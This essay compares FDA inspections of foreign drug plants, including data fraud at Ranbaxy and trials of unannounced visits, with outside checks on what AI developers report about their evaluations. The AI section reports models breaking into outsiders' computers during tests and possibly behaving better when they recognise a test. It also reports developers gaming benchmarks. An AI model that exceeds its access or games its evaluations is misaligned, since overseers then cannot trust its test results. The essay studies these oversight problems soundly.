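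The first visit, planned for a Monday, was to a Ranbaxy plant in northern India, almost certainly Toansa. Agrawal feared that word of the visit had leaked and sent the two inspectors on Sunday instead. They found dozens of workers backdating forms, and a notebook listing the documents the workers still had to forge. If the inspectors had come on Monday, many of those forms would presumably have been finished before they arrived. The trial's success therefore depended on secrecy as much as on the official notice period.

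At another plant, the inspector Peter Baker found perfect paperwork for sterility tests, but most of the samples did not exist, Eban wrote in *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?* (New York Times, 2019). According to Eban's analysis of FDA records, the share of inspections that received the FDA's most serious classification, "official action indicated", rose by almost 60% during the trial. For example, an increase from 10% to 16% would be a 60% rise.

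It is hard to know how much of this rise came from surprise. Baker had already changed his methods before the trial began. Early in 2013, at a Wockhardt plant, he and another inspector stopped a worker sneaking records out of the building in a garbage bag. The papers led him to evidence that the plant had knowingly released vials of insulin containing metal fragments. After that he refused guided tours, went straight to the quality control laboratory and searched its computers himself, and other inspectors learned from him. The FDA also increased its inspections in India from 114 in fiscal 2014 to 204 in 2015, so it may have been visiting different kinds of plants.

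Indian industry blamed some of the findings on the inspectors' approach. P. V. Appaji, who headed India's drug export council, linked the growing number of observations on Form 483s to unannounced visits. He argued that cultural differences and body language could cause misunderstandings, and wanted Indian regulators present, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA rejects Pharmexcil claims it no longer lets Indian regulators know* (2015). The FDA disputed the claim that it had stopped telling Indian regulators about its visits. Misunderstandings might explain some minor observations, but not a notebook of documents to forge.

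### Why the trial ended

The FDA ended the trial in the summer of 2015 and later went back to announcing routine inspections in advance. When a journalist asked why, a spokesperson said only that the agency had evaluated the trial and decided to discontinue it. Eban suspected that political pressure for more cheap generics had contributed to the decision.

In a fuller explanation to GAO, the FDA said that the trial, which covered a single country, lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for judging it. The agency also wanted to analyze the data it had and consider the effects on its resources and the industry. The first point is fair, since nobody had set up a proper comparison with announced visits. But that was a reason to run a better trial, and the FDA did not start another until March 2022. In 2023 and 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee was still asking the agency why it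 had stopped the first one.

The FDA kept some of Lal's changes. GAO was told that the agency no longer involved companies in booking inspectors' hotels or getting their visas. But in May 2025 the FDA promised to clarify its policies so that inspectors would refuse lodging and transport from the companies they inspect, which suggests the practice had not entirely ended.

### Twelve weeks' notice and the plant's own translator

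By 2019, inspectors who traveled from the United States generally gave foreign plants about 12 weeks' notice, according to *Drug Safety* (Denigan-Macauley, 2019), testimony to Congress on GAO's work. Inspectors based in India or China gave at most five days' notice and sometimes none, but they took part in only 10% of the inspections in India and 27% of those in China. These were officials' estimates. The FDA began recording whether it had announced an inspection only in June 2020. A month later, it began announcing all inspections because of the pandemic.

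GAO interviewed 18 inspectors who worked abroad, and 12 preferred unannounced visits. Three saw some benefits in giving notice, for example that a plant can have the right documents and staff ready for a pre-approval inspection. Some inspectors said they could still find serious problems on an announced visit by checking when employees had created, changed or deleted electronic records.

The FDA generally relies on the plant to supply a translator, who may be an employee or a consultant working for the company. One inspector in China had to translate with a phone app because nobody at the plant spoke English. Another said that the translators were sometimes consultants who seemed to be coaching the company. Interviews, which the FDA's Paul Vogel had recommended in 1990, are much less useful if the company controls the translation. The FDA has designed a trial in China that would use State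 Department interpreters in 34 to 119 inspections. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), the trial was unlikely to begin before October 2024.

Inspectors also have little time. Those who specialize in foreign plants typically make three-week trips with two or three inspections back to back, and most inspections have only one inspector. An inspector who notices a suspicious file near the end of the week may have to leave it and catch a flight to the next country.

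The number of foreign drug inspections rose until 2016, collapsed in the pandemic and has only partly recovered:

| Fiscal year | India | China | All foreign | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 140 | 59 | 625 | 1,184 |
| 2016 | 207 | 173 | 1,035 | 882 |
| 2019 | 305 | 167 | 977 | 694 |
| 2021 | 9 | 25 | 59 | 306 |
| 2023 | 212 | 90 | 621 | 444 |

In January 2024 the FDA counted 2,763 foreign plants that it should inspect. At its 2023 rate of inspection, it would take more than four years to visit each one once. The FDA uses a risk model to choose plants for routine visits, rather than inspecting them in rotation, and gives priority to those it has never inspected or has not visited for five years.

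The main obstacle to doing more is a shortage of inspectors. The FDA had 51 vacancies for drug inspectors in June 2024, about twice as many as in November 2021. Four of its seven posts in India and seven of its nine in China were empty. From October 2021 to June 2024, it hired 105 people into its main group of inspectors and lost the same number. New recruits usually need two or three years of experience before they inspect foreign plants, so the group can lose skill even when its headcount is steady. In May 2025 unnamed FDA officials said that recent staff cuts had made it harder for inspection teams to keep up, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025).

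### A second trial and a new policy

The FDA designed its second trial of unannounced visits much more carefully than its first. The trial covers India and China and compares visits on 72 hours' notice or less with visits announced at least eight weeks ahead. The FDA plans about 250 inspections of each kind and is recording costs, findings and inspectors' opinions.

By May 2024 the FDA had started 110 unannounced inspections and 32 announced ones. Travel restrictions and new security laws had slowed the work in China. The agency also sends two inspectors on each unannounced visit for safety, which leaves fewer people for other inspections. An early review of the Indian visits found few practical difficulties. On two visits, the inspectors found another country's regulator already there. One plant had gone out of business, and staff at another said it was not ready, so the inspectors went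 elsewhere the next day.

Even the full trial may be too small to be conclusive. Suppose that 10% of announced visits and 16% of unannounced ones lead to the most serious classification, a difference like the one Eban reported. With 250 visits of each kind, a standard statistical test would detect that difference only about half the time. The FDA is also using other measures, some of which may give a clearer answer. It told GAO that the final evaluation was several years away.

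The FDA changed its policy without waiting for that evaluation. On May 6, 2025, the day after President Trump signed an executive order on drug manufacturing, the agency announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants making food, medicines and other medical products. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, called advance notice for foreign companies a "double standard". The announcement included no results from the trial and no target for the number of surprise visits. The law firm Cooley noted that the FDA had not yet released details of how it would carry out the plan (*FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025)).

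By April 2026, a presentation called *The Foreign Inspection Gap* (2026) listed unannounced visits as a type of FDA inspection from 2025 onward. These visits will do little at plants the FDA rarely inspects. A related study found that the FDA inspected foreign plants much less intensively in 2024 than in 2014, and that foreign plants failed inspections at up to 1.8 times the rate of American ones, according to the press release *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge* (EIN Presswire, 2026). The study's lead author runs a company in the field and may benefit from concern about the problem, but GAO's figures also show fewer foreign inspections in 2023 than before the pandemic.

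### How often inspectors find fabricated data

The FDA classifies inspections by how serious the problems are, not by whether anyone lied, so its results do not directly show how much fraud inspectors find. Inspectors found some deficiency in 64% of foreign inspections from fiscal 2012 through 2018, and 8% received the most serious classification. That 8% includes inspections of plants with fabricated data, but also one of an Indian plant where an inspector saw a live moth floating in raw material.

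Other counts also mix fraud with other violations. Brennan (2015), in *FDA Form 483s From India*, reviewed 50 of these forms and found that most observations concerned fairly commonplace problems with documents or procedures. A few were much worse, such as employees altering official documents in front of an inspector. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that the FDA had banned more than 40 Indian plants since 2008, for reasons ranging from data fraud to hygiene.

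Baker's record suggests that fabrication was far more common than the official figures imply. Eban reports that he found fraudulent or deceptive data at 29 of the 38 plants he inspected in India and 38 of the 48 he inspected in China, or 78% overall. These plants were not a random sample, and the FDA may have sent Baker to ones it already distrusted. Deceptive data at a plant also need not involve a drug sold in the United States. Even so, he is unlikely to have happened to visit most of the dishonest plants in both countries, so other inspectors were probably missing a good deal of fraud.

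The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) found large differences between inspectors on visits to India and China from January 2014 to April 2024, counting only those who had done at least ten inspections in one of the countries. Sixteen inspectors found problems on all of their more than 325 visits to Indian plants, while two others found none in a combined 24 visits. Three inspectors whom the committee picked for their reputation for thoroughness reported no problems on at most 9.5% of their visits in India. If the two who found no problems had been equally thorough and had visited similar plants, 24 clean reports out of 24 would have been practically impossible.

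The committee suspected differences in skill and said it was considering whether bribery could explain some of the results. Differences between plants are unlikely to account for such a wide gap, although the FDA does not assign plants at random and some inspectors may have had better ones. The committee counted compliance problems of any kind, and most, such as a dirty floor or a missing signature, are easier to spot than a well-forged test result. An inspector who finds none in two dozen visits is therefore unlikely to notice invented data.

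### Findings that supervisors soften

An inspector's finding does not always keep a drug out of the country. Eban obtained records showing that from 2013 to 2018, FDA officials downgraded the results for more than 100 Indian plants from "official action indicated" to "voluntary action indicated", which leaves the company to correct the problems itself. Some inspectors complained to GAO about such changes. A supervisor may have good reasons for a downgrade, such as weak evidence, but has usually not seen the plant.

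The FDA also lets in some drugs from plants it has banned, as it did with a Ranbaxy antiviral in 2008. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that since 2013 the FDA had exempted at least 150 drugs or ingredients made at more than 20 banned factories, nearly all of them in India, mainly to prevent shortages. An exemption may well be the right decision when a patient needs a cancer drug that only one plant makes. But exemptions also give a company that makes a scarce drug less to fear from an inspection, and patients have no easy way to find out that their drug came from a banned plant.

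The House committee worried that fear of shortages was making the FDA more lenient in general. In the Asia Pacific region, the share of for-cause inspections that received the most serious classification fell from 39.7% in 2019 to 17.8% in 2023, and the share that led to a warning letter fell from 15.9% to 4.4%. Another possible explanation is that some of the tips behind these inspections were weaker. GAO reported that the FDA was doing more for-cause inspections than before the pandemic, partly because it was getting more tips.

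### Testing the tablets instead

If inspectors miss so much, the FDA could test more of the drugs themselves. FDA scientists tested 252 samples from 46 companies in the United States, Canada, Europe, India and elsewhere in Asia, in what they believed was the largest comparison of its kind (Fisher, Viehmann and colleagues, 2020, *Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US*). They chose drugs that were hard to make and had a history of complaints, recalls or similar problems.

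All 252 contained an acceptable dose and dissolved properly. This is good evidence against the idea that Indian generics are generally weak, and it agrees with the FDA's 1989 and 1990 tests, in which about 99% of samples passed. The results for consistency were more mixed. Indian generics fell below a common manufacturing benchmark for dissolution in three of the study's four groups of drugs, and American generics did in one. However, the researchers noted that some American generics were no more consistent than Indian ones.

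The study provides much less evidence about whether the manufacturers' data were true, because a good tablet could still come with false records, as in 1989. The FDA had collected all the samples by the end of 2015, mostly from the manufacturers or from imports, and tested them only for dose and dissolution. In 2018 companies began recalling blood pressure drugs because the drugs contained a probable carcinogen, which neither test would detect.

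Eleven manufacturers had less consistent dissolution results, although their drugs still passed, and four of them later received FDA warning letters about unreliable data. Fisher and colleagues do not report how many of the more consistent manufacturers got such letters, so this could be a coincidence. But a company that struggles to make uniform tablets might plausibly be more tempted to adjust its test results.

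The researchers also found that manufacturers with more consistent products later reported fewer defects to the FDA. This finding is harder to interpret because the manufacturers write the reports themselves. Ranbaxy had failed to report bad results for Sotret and gabapentin on time, so a lack of reports can mean that a company's drugs are good or that it is hiding bad ones.

### What a clean report is worth

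Suppose that 100 of 1,000 plants fabricate data, that inspections catch 20% of them, and that inspectors never wrongly accuse a plant. The inspectors catch 20 plants and pass 980, of which 80 fabricate data. A plant that passes has an 8.2% chance of fabricating data, compared with 10% before the inspection. If inspections catch 80% instead, the chance falls to 2.2%.

The result also depends heavily on how common fabrication is to begin with:

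| Plants that fabricate data | Share of them that inspectors catch | Plants that pass, out of 1,000 | Share of passing plants still fabricating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 980 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 920 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 900 | 44.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 600 | 16.7% |

All these inputs are invented. Nobody knows the real values, because a successful fabrication looks the same in the FDA's database as an honest result. Baker's 78% might be close to the true rate for the plants he visited, but it cannot be applied to other plants. The share of fraud that inspectors catch is even harder to estimate, because that requires knowing how many frauds they missed. Missed frauds are usually discovered only if somebody talks or a later inspector finds them, as happened at Paonta Sahib after the plant passed inspection in December 2004.

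Several clean reports may not be much better than one. If each inspection independently had a 20% chance of catching fabrication, two clean reports would lower the risk of fabrication from 10% to about 6.6%. But a method of hiding data that fools one inspector will often fool the next, particularly if both announce their visits and start with the same guided tour. A clean report from an inspector who uses Baker's methods is stronger evidence than one from an inspector who has never found a problem.

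The FDA could estimate how much its inspectors miss by sending a skilled second team, without notice, to a random sample of plants that recently passed inspection. Sending the team only to suspicious plants would make the estimate too high. Even with a random sample, the estimate would be a minimum, because the second team would miss some fabrications too. The repeat inspections would also occupy experienced inspectors, and in June 2024 the FDA had only three based in India and two in China.

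## 2025 to 2026: checking what AI developers report about their tests

No American law requires AI developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, so few of the checks that eventually exposed Ranbaxy exist for them. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what a developer publishes and any access it chooses to give.

### What an evaluation is and what outsiders see

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks or questions that testers give to a model under specified conditions, with a rule for scoring the answers. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, and others measure how it behaves, such as how often it helps with dangerous requests. Developers usually publish the main results in a document called a system card.

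METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, though it occasionally misread complicated instructions. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, so METR also relied on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

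METR relied more heavily on Anthropic three months later, when it assessed Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly filled in an "assurance checklist" about its model GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its own test results were not misleading.

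Under these arrangements, METR is more like an FDA reviewer than an FDA inspector. It can ask questions and run some tests, but much of what it knows comes from documents and answers that the company prepared. The public usually sees only the summary.

### Three ways to mislead

A developer could report a score for a test it never ran, as Ranbaxy allegedly did when it reported stability results for samples that did not exist. It could run real tests but publish only the favorable results, as chemists at Toansa did when they repeated a test until it passed. Or it could test one model and release another, much as Vitarine put a competitor's drug in its own capsules for testing.

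Different evidence exposes each of these three faults, though people often call them all cheating on benchmarks. The full test logs could show that a company ran a test ten times and reported only the best result. They would not show that the company tested the wrong model, because they would be a complete and accurate record of that test. An outsider who repeats the test on the released model might get a worse score in all three cases, and would then have to find out why.

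### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

The best-known case of testing a different model involved Meta, the owner of Facebook. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download, but it entered a different version in LMArena, a popular website that ranks models by visitors' votes. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta's entry ranked very highly.

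The entry, labeled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was different from the model that people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta had not made it clear enough that it had tuned this version to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the customized model tended to write longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, The Decoder (2025) reported. LMArena ranked the ordinary version 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

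Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labeled its entry correctly. However, Meta did not mention that the results didn't apply to the version people could download. The case is still milder than Vitarine's, because Vitarine disguised the switch, while a careful reader could have noticed the word "Experimental" in Meta's entry. That word did not show how differently the two versions performed.

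Yann LeCun, Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had raised its scores by choosing a different model for each benchmark, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He was leaving to start his own company, The Decoder reported, and may have had reasons to be critical. The practice he described does not require made-up numbers, though "fudged" could suggest them. Every score could be real even though no single model had achieved them all.

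In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported a separate problem: LMArena, then also known as Chatbot Arena, let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's ranking for models that handle images. They couldn't see these versions' scores, so they couldn't show how much Meta had gained. Several of the authors also worked for Cohere, which had competing models on the leaderboard.

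Their most convincing evidence is an experiment in which they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The gap between the identical copies is no bigger than chance would explain, which is the problem. The margins of error in the experiment imply that a score typically misses the true value by about 11 points. If a company entered 27 identical copies and each score varied independently by this much, the best would come out about 22 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so choosing among them would usually raise the score further. (The paper's own simulations are hard to use, because it gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for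 20 in another.)

Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once. The FDA already has a similar rule for failed bioequivalence studies.

LMArena measures which answers people like, not whether a model is safe. But a developer could use the same methods in safety tests. It could test an unusually cautious version and release one that refuses fewer requests, or run a test several times and report the lowest rate of dangerous answers.

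### Has a developer invented safety results?

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that an AI developer fabricated safety test results. The known problems are mistakes, weak evidence and disputed interpretations.

The closest case to a false figure is a small error in a survey. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

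A more serious error concerned Anthropic's safeguards. The company found that filters meant to block help with bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. It then downgraded a favorable assessment it had published in February 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company disclosed the gap, which was unnoticed rather than fraudulent, but readers in February could not have known that the assessment was wrong.

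Anthropic also sent Congress a letter about incidents in which its models had broken into outsiders' computers during tests. It blamed a technical misconfiguration and said the incidents were not evidence of "misaligned goals," a claim it later walked back. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts that chief executive Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. The dispute was over what the incidents meant, and nobody accused the company of making them up.

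No fabrication by an AI developer has been proven, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. Ranbaxy's data looked acceptable to the FDA until Dinesh Thakur contacted the agency in 2005. Few outsiders have seen an AI developer's original test records, and those who have were invited.

### Four drug checks and their AI counterparts

The checks that exposed false drug data suggest some ways to test what AI developers report. None of them is a perfect match.

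| Drug check | Possible AI check | What it could expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep samples of the tested drug | Store the model with a digital fingerprint | A switch between testing and release | The same model can behave differently with other instructions or filters |
| Read the raw data | Read full test logs | Missing, repeated or altered tests | Files are easy to change and too numerous to read |
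| Compare ingredients used with batch size | Compare computing records with reported tests | Invented tests or undisclosed repeats | The company may control both sets of records |
| Repeat the bioequivalence study | Have an outsider rerun the evaluation | A result that does not hold up | The test may not measure the danger |

A model is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. A standard program can reduce the file to a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters even one number. If a developer gave the fingerprint to an outsider before testing, an inspector could later recalculate it from the model in use and check whether the two matched.

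This would fix a weakness in most outside testing. A tester who reaches the model over the internet cannot tell which model is answering, just as the FDA could not tell at first that Bolar's sample was the brand-name drug. But developers update their models often, so a mismatch could be innocent, and the fingerprint would not show how much had changed. A match would not prove that the product was unchanged, because a product can lose a safeguard even if its weights stay the same, as happened with Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters. The stored sample would have to include the filters, the hidden instructions and the settings.

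Test logs can reveal more than a laboratory notebook because they can record everything the model wrote and did. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three of the break-ins after scanning about 141,000 logs. The scan missed some logs that contained a fourth break-in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company found these logs only in August, when preparing material to share with METR, an outside organization, led it to look again.

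Anthropic then searched about 481 million logs. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude, its own model, reviewed without finding any other incidents as serious. No team of people could have read that much, so inspectors of AI tests would also have to rely on software, preferably not from the company they are inspecting. They would also need copies made at the time of the tests, because somebody can edit a digital log without leaving the traces that a rewritten notebook would. If the company sent an outsider a digital fingerprint of each log on the day of the test, any later changes would be obvious, but the company could still leave out a test altogether.

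Computing records could help check what a developer reports about its tests. Suppose a developer reports running 1,000 tasks once each, using about 2 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per task. The test should have used about 2 billion tokens. If the records show 10 billion, the company may have run the test five times and reported one run. If they show half a billion, it cannot have run all the tasks as described, much as Par could not have made 50,000 tablets from the raw material for 25,000.

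A few extra runs would be hard to notice in a large company's total computing use, so the inspector would need records for individual jobs. Paul Vogel's warning about audits also applies, because a company that controls both the computing records and the test logs can make them agree. Bills from an outside cloud provider would be better evidence.

The clearest advantage AI evaluations have over drug tests is that they are easier to rerun. Repeating a bioequivalence study takes volunteers, blood samples and weeks of work, while an outsider with access to a model can repeat many evaluations in days. Suppose a developer reports that its model helps with 1% of a certain kind of dangerous request, when the true rate is 3%. An outsider sends the model 1,000 such requests and investigates if it helps with more than 15. This test would catch the false figure more than 99% of the time, and would wrongly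 flag a developer that had accurately reported 1% only about 5% of the time.

Repeating a developer's test can confirm the reported result without showing that the model is safe. A tablet dissolves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model may recognize a test and behave better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that its models do this more often than the company believes. In that case, an outsider who repeated the test would get the same misleading result.

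The larger difficulty is that nobody has agreed on what a valid safety test is. Bioequivalence studies have an agreed numerical pass mark, but there is no settled way to measure the risk that AI systems escape human control, as Cotra (2026) pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report benchmark scores, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra also observed that companies do not make standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or disprove, so she worried that talk of "auditing" was premature given the state of the science. An inspector can catch a developer that lies about a test score, but would find it much harder to check a bare claim that the risk is "low".

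### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The company let METR read an internal version with material the public did not see.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That makes the estimate less reassuring, because models are becoming more capable. The reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

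Examples withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing from the company. However, they described their review as fairly lightweight. It relied entirely on the internal report, and they had no raw data to check the report against.

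METR was already getting closer access by then. According to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff were starting to use its internal tools and systems with nearly the same permissions as its own risk team. It said it had also given them company computers and office space. Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information and used it extensively. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the study, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers."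 METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Drug companies also have trade secrets, and the FDA reads them without publishing them. The public can accept this partly because the FDA is a government agency that can stop sales. METR has no such power. Amodei compared evaluators who work inside a company to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong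 social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thought that many of them would not meet the independence rules for accountants.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, which matters most if a company has something to hide. The objection about independence is also serious, but METR's published criticisms suggest that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. A dishonest company would probably choose a more agreeable reviewer, as American Therapeutics may have done when it hired a consultant to check its applications.

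### The law in late 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful AI models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, the same limit Congress set for generic drug companies in 1992. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers, but it offers them no reward like the one Thakur received. State officials get incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments, but they have no general power to inspect a developer's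 records on site.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also prohibits false statements. Unlike California's law, it has no whistleblower protections of its own.

The European Union gives its regulators the most access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and seek access to the source code. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU whistleblower law also covers people who report violations of the Act.

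In September 2026, U.S. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws, so California's ban on false statements might be lost unless Congress wrote a similar one.
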